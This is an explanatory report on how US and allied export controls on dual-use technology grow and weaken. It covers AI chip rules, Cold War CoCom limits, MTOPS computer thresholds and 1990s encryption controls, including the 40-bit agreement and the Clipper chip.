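# Why export controls on dual-use technology grow and weaken: encryption, intrusion software and AI chips

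## What an export control is and how it changes

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries or to foreign nationals. Governments use these limits to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from rivals, terrorists and states under embargo. Deciding what to restrict is easier for fighter jets than for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A chip that trains a chatbot, for example, can also run a weapons simulation. Blocking all trade in such technology would sacrifice a great deal of commerce, but allowing all of it would help equip rivals. Officials therefore restrict some of it, using criteria such as processing speed, encryption key length or destination country, and they keep revising the limits.

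### Munitions and dual-use goods

In the United States, the State Department keeps the Munitions List, for military goods, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, for dual-use goods. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains how the two systems differ for sellers. A munitions exporter needs an individually approved license (government permission for a given export) that specifies the product and the actual customer. Getting one can take months, and naming the customer is awkward for companies that sell through resellers. The State Department can also refuse a sale when the buyer will get the product elsewhere, because the munitions law "makes no provision for the probable effectiveness of export policy." Commerce works mostly with broad categories of product and destination,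 and it weighs foreign availability, meaning whether the target can buy a comparable product from suppliers the control does not reach.

The State Department decides which list an item belongs on, and the choice is often arguable. Diffie and Landau's example is the Boeing 707, an airliner whose military versions carried cargo, refueled other aircraft and gathered intelligence. Washington let Boeing export the 707 anyway, as a business necessity. Sometimes a small difference decides the list. According to the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the dual-use list, Commerce controls rifle magazines that hold up to 50 rounds and State controls larger ones.

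### One entry on the list

Each item on the Commerce list has a classification number. The entry for AI chips, 3A090, illustrates every part of a control. The text below is as it stood on August 12, 2026.

The item is an integrated circuit with one or more digital processing units, a description broad enough to take in graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors and custom AI chips. The threshold, the technical figure above which BIS controls an item, rests on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

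TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

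A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters, excluding silicon with older, flat transistors. Paragraph a of the entry, the stricter one, covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more. Paragraph b covers some weaker or less dense chips.

A data-center chip that performs 120 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 1,920. If it has 300 square millimeters of silicon, its density is 6.4 and it falls under paragraph a, alongside the most powerful chips. At 500 square millimeters, the density is 3.84 and the chip falls under paragraph b. At 800, the density is 2.4 and the entry does not cover it. Without the density test, a buyer could replace one large controlled chip with several small ones made by the same advanced process.

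Whether an export needs a license also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups; group D:5, for example, holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The August text still required a license to send a chip covered by paragraph a anywhere in the world. This was misleading because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule behind that requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In November 2026, BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with one for certain country groups and five more countries.

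An export can require a license because of its end use even when its destination alone would not require one. For example, BIS requires a license for some gun sights when the buyer is a military user. The November 2026 rule takes the same approach to AI chips, requiring a license for sales to data centers that the seller knows will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule's weak point is that it depends on what the seller knows.

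Each license requirement has a review policy that guides how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides applications. The policy can range from a presumption of approval, through case-by-case review, to a presumption of denial. For AI chips, the policy is in section 742.6 of the regulations, separate from the list entry. That section also sets out the license requirements by destination. Officials can therefore move from a near-ban to allowing regular trade, or back, without changing the list entry.

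Finally, a license exception is a standing rule that allows some exports without a license. An exporter can ship $500 worth of rifle barrels to eligible countries under an exception for low-value shipments. That exception does not cover AI chips, but the August text listed five others that do. One lets a seller export a very fast chip not meant for data centers, such as a top gaming card, after notifying BIS.

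A control on bare chips alone would be easy to evade, because exporters could ship the chips inside servers. To address this, BIS's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), added paragraphs to nine other list entries to cover products containing controlled chips.

### Exports inside the country, and foreign goods under American rules

The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter (2019) defines "export" to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a California laboratory, the employer has made an export and may need a license, but neither is true if the engineer has a green card. "Technology" here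 means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so it includes instructions for making a chip but not the finished chip.

BIS also controls exports by customer. Its Entity List is a list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license, often for items that could otherwise go to the same country without one. Because the list works by name, a listed company can keep buying through a front company until investigators find the front and BIS adds it to the list. This is one reason the list seems only to get longer.

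The foreign direct product rule has the longest reach, extending controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item comes under US regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. A chip made in Taiwan on machines built with US technology can therefore be covered even if it never enters the United States. The seller must then determine separately whether the sale needs a license, based on the item, the destination, the use and the user.

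The rule's text has grown haphazardly. Part of it sat in a list of general prohibitions and part in a footnote to the Entity List until February 2022, when BIS gathered the pieces into one section (Federal Register, 2022). By December 2024 there were enough versions, each with its own inputs, products and destinations, that BIS published a table of them, *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024). The rule binds a foreign factory only as long as that factory needs American technology. BIS does not control that need, and every use of the rule gives the factory's customers a reason to look for alternatives.

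### Who writes the rules

The authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Unlike earlier export control statutes, it has no expiration date (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Normally, the Secretary of Commerce keeps the lists of controlled items and foreign persons, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and BIS does the daily work. But in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the November 2026 remote-access rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

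Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and take comments before issuing a final version, which opponents can challenge in court under the same body of administrative law. Congress exempted export controls from both requirements in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Administrative procedure* (2024). The President must still notify one Senate and one House committee in advance of amendments. The previous statute contained the same exemption, but its section *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, repealed in 2018, also stated Congress's intent that agencies propose rules for public comment before they took effect, where practicable. The current section omits that statement.

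BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which binds exporters at once and takes comments afterward. The November 2026 rule took effect on November 19, the day it was published, with comments open until January 19, 2027. A decent argument for this order is that foreign buyers would learn from a proposed chip rule exactly what to stockpile and how long they had. The drawback is that mistakes and loopholes come to light when the rule is already law, and fixing them takes another amendment. The October 2023 chip rule, also an interim final rule, was one such fix. In it, BIS answered comments on its October 2022 rule and widened that rule.

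The 2018 Act both promotes new controls and limits them. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code requires the President to run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify new technologies for control. But the Act's statement of policy limits controls to what is necessary, after full consideration of the effect on the US economy, and states that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective. Congress also told Commerce to set up a process for assessing foreign availability, which requires that the foreign item be comparable in quality and that there be enough of it to make the American control ineffective. A foreign factory that makes only a few excellent chips would not meet the second condition. These assessments sometimes lead to looser controls. In a 2015 rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments*, BIS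 opened a license exception for a type of chip-etching machine after such an assessment.

### What Wassenaar can and cannot require

Governments can respond to foreign availability by persuading other supplier countries to adopt the same control. The main forum for this is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement of 42 states founded in 1996. It is the looser successor to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Members keep a common list of arms and dual-use items, which each applies through its own law, and exchange information about their exports.

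Wassenaar members do not promise to refuse any sale. The arrangement names no target states, and each member decides for itself whether to approve the export of a listed item (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). China is not a member, but Russia is, and it has obstructed updates to the lists and used the information sharing to gather intelligence. Washington has increasingly bypassed the arrangement. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, an interim final rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security in September 2024, added semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items to match controls that U.S. partners had adopted. It also created a license exception for countries with equivalent rules.

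### Three kinds of change

Accretion is the growth of a control through successive amendments that add items, countries, uses or exceptions. For example, BIS extended its AI chip controls to Macau to prevent diversion to China, according to *Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items Expanded* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a buyer, place or use that its license or exception did not allow.

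Erosion in law is the formal weakening of a control through higher thresholds, new exceptions, non-enforcement or repeal. For example, in 2016 BIS raised the performance level at which its strictest computer controls began, in a rule titled *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, after Wassenaar members had agreed to the increase.

Erosion in effect occurs when a control loses practical force through evasion, substitutes or technical progress while the rule still stands. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an AI chip could therefore rent access to one in another country, until the November 2026 rule limited this.

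These categories overlap. A new exception makes the regulations longer and the control weaker, so it counts as both accretion and erosion in law, and the length of a rule doesn't reliably indicate its strictness. A fixed threshold like 4,800 covers more and more ordinary products as chips improve, even if the rule is never amended. If BIS later raises the number, that is erosion in law by definition, but it may only restore the control's original reach. Determining whether it does requires comparing what the target could buy before and after.

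This report examines why governments patch these rules instead of rewriting them, what weakens the rules, and what the answer implies for AI chips. Lind and Mastanduno use the Cold War to argue that controls which start narrow tend to expand, and that the expansion itself weakens enforcement and tempts allies to defect. If they are right, BIS would do better with a shorter list. But the causation may mostly run the other way, with the rules growing because buyers keep finding gaps, and then a shorter list would leave those gaps open. AI chips are a hard test for either view because so few companies can make the best ones. Lind and Mastanduno consider the semiconductor industry close to the ideal case for this kind of control, yet they still expect the controls on it to weaken with time.

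## Cold War controls and limits on computer speed, 1949 to 2006

The evidence in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that narrow controls expand comes mostly from CoCom, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949. At its largest, its 17 members were the United States, most of NATO, Japan and, at the very end, Australia. Many governments did not want to publicize that they were discriminating against the Soviet bloc, so the members relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" instead of a treaty. They met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technology. But unlike Wassenaar, CoCom let one member block another's sale (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a 2006 report for Congress).

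### Why the list grew

CoCom's members meant to ban only goods with military value. Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why this limit didn't last.

Controls grew mainly because a country's civilian and military industries are hard to separate. The same factories and engineers often serve both, so any line between strategic and ordinary trade is partly arbitrary. American officials wanted to restrict more trade whenever they felt more threatened, as they did after the outbreak of the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In the 1970s they also changed what they were trying to restrict. A Defense Department task force under Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued in 1976 that the know-how to design and manufacture a product mattered more than the product. The Pentagon then drew up a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors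 and computer networking. Officials can ask whether a shipment of trucks is going to an army, but that question makes much less sense for the knowledge of how to build trucks. Bucy's group thought even commercial computers should be controlled, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

Washington also used export controls to punish and reward Soviet behavior. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president restrict exports for foreign policy reasons, and Presidents Carter and Reagan did so over the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Carter's staff wanted to put conditions on exports of oil and gas equipment that CoCom allowed. At other times the State Department wanted looser controls, to encourage arms agreements. Exporters complained that they could not plan around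 such a policy, and the allies resented it. When Washington extended its 1981 sanctions over Poland to foreign companies, European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and honor their Soviet contracts.

Domestic politics also favored strict controls. Members of Congress who distrusted détente, the easing of tensions with Moscow in the 1970s, publicized cases in which Western trade had helped the Soviet military. The most famous case involved the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment and supplied trucks to units that invaded Afghanistan. Officials learned to keep items on the control list to be safe. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on restricting personal computers that, as *The Economist* remarked, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places."

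### Exceptions, theft and the Toshiba sale

Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow. Many more sensitive goods got through in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because of CoCom's own procedures. Members could request exceptions for items that had lost their military importance or were unlikely to have a military use, and during détente these exceptions ran into the thousands every year. The United States was no stricter than the other members. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance.

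Some members skipped the procedure. French companies sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, and the French government later argued that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. The Japanese manufacturer Toshiba Machine had been turning Soviet buyers away but reconsidered when it learned of the French sales. Together with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, it sold computer-controlled milling machines that ended up at a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to make quieter propellers. These made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. American intelligence analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987.

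This case only partly supports the theory that long lists cause defection. Toshiba sold machines for making quiet submarine propellers, which belong on even the shortest list, and it did so because a competitor was already selling. The surge in exceptions also seems to have resulted more from détente than from the length of the list. CoCom's record better supports the narrower claim that each supplier's discipline depended on that of the others.

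The Soviets often stole Western technology they could not buy. The KGB set up a department for acquiring it in 1963, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers worldwide were working on this. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had.

### How much the leaks mattered

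In the best-known estimate of the damage, from September 1985, the US government said that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Its analysts had unusually good sources, including documents from a defector in the KGB's technology department, and counted more than 2,500 pieces of Western chip-making equipment that the Soviets had acquired.

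The figure is still weak because it appeared in a paper that the government published to alert industry and allies. Robert Gates, then head of analysis at the CIA, sent copies to a writer, a Heritage Foundation director and a Senate aide on the morning of its release. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (Gates, 1985), he said that thousands more would go to defense contractors and foreign governments. The paper named no author, but Gates told the recipients that they "may find the graphics and style familiar."

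Other official estimates from the period are hard to reconcile with it. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, wrote in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years. If that was the whole lead, the Soviets had not narrowed it by 1985. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, an intelligence estimate from 1983, puts Soviet military technology generally about five years behind, but as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* forecast no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first commercial American one. Some of the difference must come from measuring different things, since a country can be close behind in its best laboratory chip and far behind in mass production.

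Even a correct figure would not isolate the effect of the leaks, because nobody knows how far the Soviets would have come without them. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without CoCom, either. The 1985 analysts expected the gap to widen again, because chips were becoming too complex to copy. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet use of Western technology in detail, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. Lind and Mastanduno saw the Soviet economy as the larger obstacle. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods, and by the time engineers had fully copied a Western plant, its technology was out of date.

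### A limit in operations per second

Until the 1990s there were few supercomputers, and American companies made nearly all of them. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. To do this, they needed a number that would separate a supercomputer from an ordinary computer.

The measure they used was composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS could in theory carry out two billion operations a second. Like TPP for AI chips, the rating was a single figure for peak speed that an exporter could calculate from the design. *Export Controls* (1998), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, noted that the rating did not show how fast a machine would finish a particular job. That also depends on things like memory and the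 connections between processors.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration divided countries into four groups for computer exports. Exports to allies such as Japan and most of Western Europe needed no license. Exports to a middle group, including most of Latin America and Southeast Asia, needed one only for very fast machines. China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and about 45 others faced lower limits, and military buyers there faced a stricter one. Sales to Iran, Iraq, North Korea and a few other countries were practically banned.

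The limits then rose quickly, and McLoughlin and Fergusson trace most of the changes. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999), as BIS was then called, published the August 1999 increase. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) covers the 2000 increases. The rule that followed the January 2002 announcement was published in the Federal Register (2002) on March 8.

| Date | License needed above (MTOPS) | Where the limit applied, and what else changed |
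|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | All exports |
| 1993 | 500 | CoCom's rules; 2,000 under the agreement with Japan, which protested and went only to 1,500 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | General limit |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in China, Russia and similar countries; 2,000 for military buyers there; 10,000 for the middle group |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in China, Russia and similar countries; 6,500 for military buyers |
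| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same civilian buyers; 30,000 or 33,000 for the middle group (McLoughlin and Fergusson give both) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in China, Russia and similar countries; 45,000 for the middle group |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | China, Russia and similar countries; the middle group joins the allies |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | China, Russia and similar countries |
| April 2006 | MTOPS abandoned | A new measure, adjusted peak performance, with new limits |

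The limit rose almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, doubling about once a year. Over the same period, Congress added procedures for exports. In November 1997, after unlicensed American computers were found in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, it required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to China, Russia or similar countries. Officials had ten days to object. Commerce also had to inspect every such machine after delivery, and the president had to justify each increase in the notification level to Congress and then wait six months.

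These inspections were of limited use because they could confirm where a computer was but not what it was doing, and China allowed none until 1998. By January 2002 Commerce had a backlog of about 700, some of them for machines that had become too slow to control. The House still voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing the requirements. The computer rules therefore grew and weakened in law at the same time, because Congress was adding procedures while presidents raised the limits.

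### How ordinary computers overtook the limits

In 1992, the Commerce Department classed any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) as a supercomputer. Six years later, GAO reported that a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip was rated at 408 MTOPS, about twice as much. By 2004, new desktop computers ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The January 1996 limits for sales to China were 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. If Washington had kept those limits, an American company would have needed a license to sell some ordinary office computers to a Chinese bank.

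Some increases in the limit followed particular products. The 2002 increase reportedly came in response to Intel's Itanium chip, rated at 6,500 MTOPS. A popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, which became the new limit. The president had to send Congress a report justifying the change, and according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the report focused on how available such computers were.

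Computers keep their military uses when they become common, although availability is still a reasonable consideration. American engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. On paper, three of the 1998 personal computers could match it. Each increase in the limit therefore gave up control over some military applications, but the government argued that it had already lost that control in practice.

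### Clusters

A buyer could also get past the limit without waiting for faster chips by clustering, which means linking many ordinary computers to work on parts of one problem at the same time. The rules applied to individual machines, so a cluster could exceed the limit even though none of its parts needed a license. At 408 MTOPS each, 69 of the 1998 personal computers add up to just over 28,000 MTOPS, the limit for China from August 2000. GAO reported that by then researchers had built clusters from readily available parts with ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. One cluster was at a research center in India, a country under the same limit as China. Another Indian facility, which was on the Entity List, advertised that it had developed its own cluster design.

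Adding up the speeds of a cluster's machines overstates what the cluster can do, because the machines lose time exchanging data. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. But the scientists also said the necessary expertise existed worldwide, including in China. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security." A Commerce advisory committee looked at three replacements for MTOPS and found none that would solve the problem.

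There is less evidence about how much clustering helped foreign militaries. A House committee under Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese users were combining weaker American machines into stronger systems. But a year earlier, GAO had asked federal agencies whether countries of concern were illegally upgrading American computers past the limits, and the agencies offered no evidence of it.

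### When a limit can be enforced

The 1996 rules drew heavily on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that some computers cannot be controlled effectively and tried to identify them by six features, which were computing power, how easily the owner can upgrade the machine, physical size, the number of units sold, whether the manufacturer sells directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. A small machine that thousands of people buy from dealers, for example, is much harder to track than a room-sized one that its maker installs for thirty customers. The study estimated that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand. It also argued that any model becomes uncontrollable after about two years on the open market,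 because the first owners start replacing their machines and the manufacturer no longer knows where the old ones go.

Goodman and colleagues judged whether a computer was "uncontrollable" partly by whether tracking it cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. They put the upper limit of uncontrollable speeds at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American military applications needed about 7,000 MTOPS, or 10,000 and more. A sensible export limit would be above the speeds the government could no longer track and below those that important military work required.

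The administration adopted the 7,000 figure for civilian buyers but chose 2,000 for military ones, which its own consultants had called unenforceable. Officials could not explain the choice to GAO. GAO was more critical of the consultants' study, in which it found no data to support the claim that these computers were uncontrollable and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. The consultants also had not assessed what China or Russia could do with faster machines, although that was part of their assignment. They said the government did not collect the necessary information.

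GAO also checked foreign availability and found little. American companies dominated the market, Japan and Germany had similar controls, and Chinese, Indian and Russian computers were few and slow. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept and that what mattered was how widely computers were available anywhere, including from American companies. I think both arguments had merit, but Commerce's was partly circular.

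Fast computers were widely available abroad largely because American companies were selling them there. Exports of these machines rose from 301 in fiscal 1995 to 3,330 in fiscal 1997, while approved licenses fell from 395 to 42. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that US sales were helping to create foreign availability.

A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), sets out three conditions that must all hold for any limit on computer speed to work. There must be important military problems that a country cannot solve well without fast computers. Some country of concern must have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems. And the computers must have features that make control possible.

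By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had all concluded that MTOPS did not work and should be dropped. The think tank also wanted to abolish the computer controls. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls, but the 1997 law prevented it. Little trade was at stake by then. In 2004 the United States sold China $780 million worth of computers and components, while all license applications for computer equipment, software and technology for China totaled $35 million that fiscal year.

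In December 2005, Wassenaar members agreed to replace MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added the new measure to US rules on April 24, 2006. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, weighted and expressed in trillions per second. Critics had already objected that changing the unit would merely replace one measure of relative speed with another.

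## Rules on encryption, 1976 to 1998: key lengths and key escrow

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, almost all its buyers were armies, diplomats and intelligence agencies, so the State Department put every encryption product on the Munitions List, whatever its purpose. This cost exporters little business until computers began sending each other payments and orders. Diffie and Landau point out that people on the telephone can check who they are talking to by recognizing a voice or asking a question. Computers need encryption to do this, as well as to keep their messages private.

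Officials tried for a time to separate civilian from military encryption by strength. But banks transferring large sums need encryption as strong as the military's, and both may run it on the same kind of office computer. The State Department took its advice on these exports from the National Security Agency (NSA), which had good reason to want little encryption abroad because it intercepts foreign communications.

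### Encryption leaves the military

In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed a Data Encryption Standard (DES) for government data that was sensitive but not classified. IBM had designed it with suggestions from the NSA. The key shrank from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56 in the standard, and critics suspected the NSA of deliberately weakening the design or hiding a back door in it. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the shorter key did weaken DES considerably. But a congressional review found that IBM had made the changes freely, and some of the NSA's other suggestions seem to have strengthened DES against a kind of attack that few people then knew about. The government adopted the standard in 1977, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

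The other change came from universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate securely, which could mean sending a courier. Public-key methods let strangers communicate securely over an open line, and internet commerce depends on them. Diffie therefore has a stake in the history he and Landau wrote, and both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems when they wrote it.

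The NSA first tried to control encryption research. One of its employees warned an engineering society that a talk by the Stanford group could violate export law, because foreigners might learn controlled information from it. The university consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead. From 1980, researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA for review before publication, and the agency asked for few changes. Diffie and Landau argue that the government then saw that it could still use export law to control what companies sold.

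### Counting keys

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the encryption method has no flaw, an attacker can do no better than try the values one by one, so each added bit doubles the work. Finding a 56-bit key therefore takes 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times as much work as finding a 40-bit key.

The table lists the key lengths that mattered in the 1990s and how long a computer testing a million keys a second would take to try every possible key. On average, it would find the right one in half that time.

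| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | The 1992 export agreement |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years | DES; the 1996 and 1998 export rules |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585,000 years | The 1995 escrow proposal; the 1998 Wassenaar terms |
| 80 bits | 1.2 septillion | 38 billion years | The Clipper chip |

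The work divides easily, so a thousand such computers could try every 56-bit key in a little over two years. Faster computers shorten all these times, so a 40-bit limit goes on allowing the same products, but they protect their users less every year. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, the limit has to rise by one bit every eighteen months to allow the same level of protection. The MTOPS limits on computer speed, by contrast, came to cover ordinary office machines, and exporters wanted them raised for that reason.

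### Why the NSA feared weak encryption too

The NSA resisted exports even of encryption it could break, because widespread encryption would have made it harder to select which messages to record. Interception equipment scans a great deal of traffic and has a fraction of a second to record or discard each message. It can record encrypted messages as potentially interesting while few people encrypt, but once many do, encryption no longer helps identify the messages that matter, and recording them all fills the disks. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, nevertheless thought that 40-bit encryption on even a few percent of the world's communications would have been a formidable barrier to intelligence.

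They estimate that a personal computer in 1992 needed about a month to break one 40-bit message. At that rate, breaking a million messages a day would have kept some 30 million personal computers busy. The NSA surely had much faster equipment, but it would still have had to break each message before learning whether it was worth reading.

Controls could therefore be useful even if anyone determined to get encryption could do so, as long as they kept it from becoming a standard feature of ordinary software. Senior officials told the National Research Council that they expected technology to reduce what they could intercept in the long run. The council's committee concluded that the controls served mainly to delay the spread of strong encryption and to keep the government informed about the industry. Any company that wanted to export had to show officials how its product worked, and those talks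 influenced what it later sold.

The evidence for delay was fairly good. More than half of the world's sales in information technology came from the United States. Few foreign companies built encryption into general software, and a January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found none that did. Critics cited a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems that had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but most were separate programs that users had to buy and run on their own. The Research Council's committee read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products and found serious mistakes. One British product, for example, accepted a one-character key. The committee warned that American products were not necessarily safer.

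Two facts weaken the government's case. The major powers wrote their own codes, which American export rules could not restrict. Americans could legally buy any kind of encryption but hardly used it, so lack of interest must explain some of the delay abroad. The committee, thirteen of whose sixteen members had security clearances, accepted that the controls had slowed the use of encryption but concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended making products with DES easy to export.

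### The 40-bit agreement of 1992

Until 1983 every encryption export needed its own State Department license. Officials then made exceptions, one kind of product or buyer at a time. In 1983 they began to allow sales to several users under one license. By 1990 they had given the Commerce Department control over exports of products that only verify identity or detect tampering. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, because the NSA and its allies in government accepted that the financial system needed it.

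Makers of ordinary software wanted the rules loosened further. According to *Code Words*, an October 1992 report in *Reason* magazine, the NSA had used the old munitions rules to block even antivirus programs. American allies had dropped their own bans after the Soviet collapse. When Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill to lift export controls on all commercially available encryption, the NSA agreed to a compromise with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, on July 17, 1992. (Diffie and Landau name the parties as the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, which owned the approved methods.) Companies could export mass-market programs that used RC2 or RC4, two secret RSA methods, with keys of up to 40 bits. Industry representatives could also meet the NSA twice a year to ask for further changes.

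The journalist Simson Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption* that DES would stay barred from mass-market exports. He estimated that breaking a 40-bit message would take a year on a computer running 100 million instructions a second, far longer than Diffie and Landau's estimate of a month on a personal computer. Even by Garfinkel's estimate, a few hundred NeXT workstations could do it in a day, according to a software director at the company. RSA's president thought the most likely attackers were engineers using their employer's machines at night.

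The Research Council's committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none and guessed that the number came from political bargaining. The detailed conditions were strict. For example, the product had to prevent users from altering its encryption, and the company had to encrypt test data from the State Department and send back the result. The department published these conditions in a newsletter instead of the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

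Even minor changes to the rules could take years. An American who carried a laptop with encryption abroad needed a temporary export license, although everyone involved agreed that such trips were harmless. The Clinton administration promised an exemption in February 1994 and issued it in February 1996. Travelers who used it had to keep records for five years.

### The Clipper chip and key escrow

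In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. Small companies already sold such equipment, but AT&T could sell it to the general public, and police with a court order for a wiretap would hear only noise. On April 16, 1993, the White House announced an alternative, a chip called Clipper that would use a secret NSA encryption method called Skipjack. Skipjack's 80-bit keys would be about 17 million times harder to find than DES keys. But two federal agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, and officials with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt calls.

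Key escrow is an arrangement in which a copy of an encryption key is kept so that the government can obtain it. Under earlier rules, officials had to choose between letting people have strong encryption and being able to read their messages. Escrow was meant to allow both. The computing society ACM (1994) found that civil libertarians, police, industry and national security experts all agreed that the country needed strong encryption. They disagreed partly about harms, such as what criminals would do with unbreakable codes, and even more about values.

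Almost all the public comments were hostile, but the government adopted the standard in February 1994 as a voluntary one. AT&T put Clipper into its telephone device, but few others wanted the chip. The encryption method was secret, so outsiders could not examine it, and it was available only in hardware. Foreign buyers also had little reason to choose a telephone whose keys the US government held.

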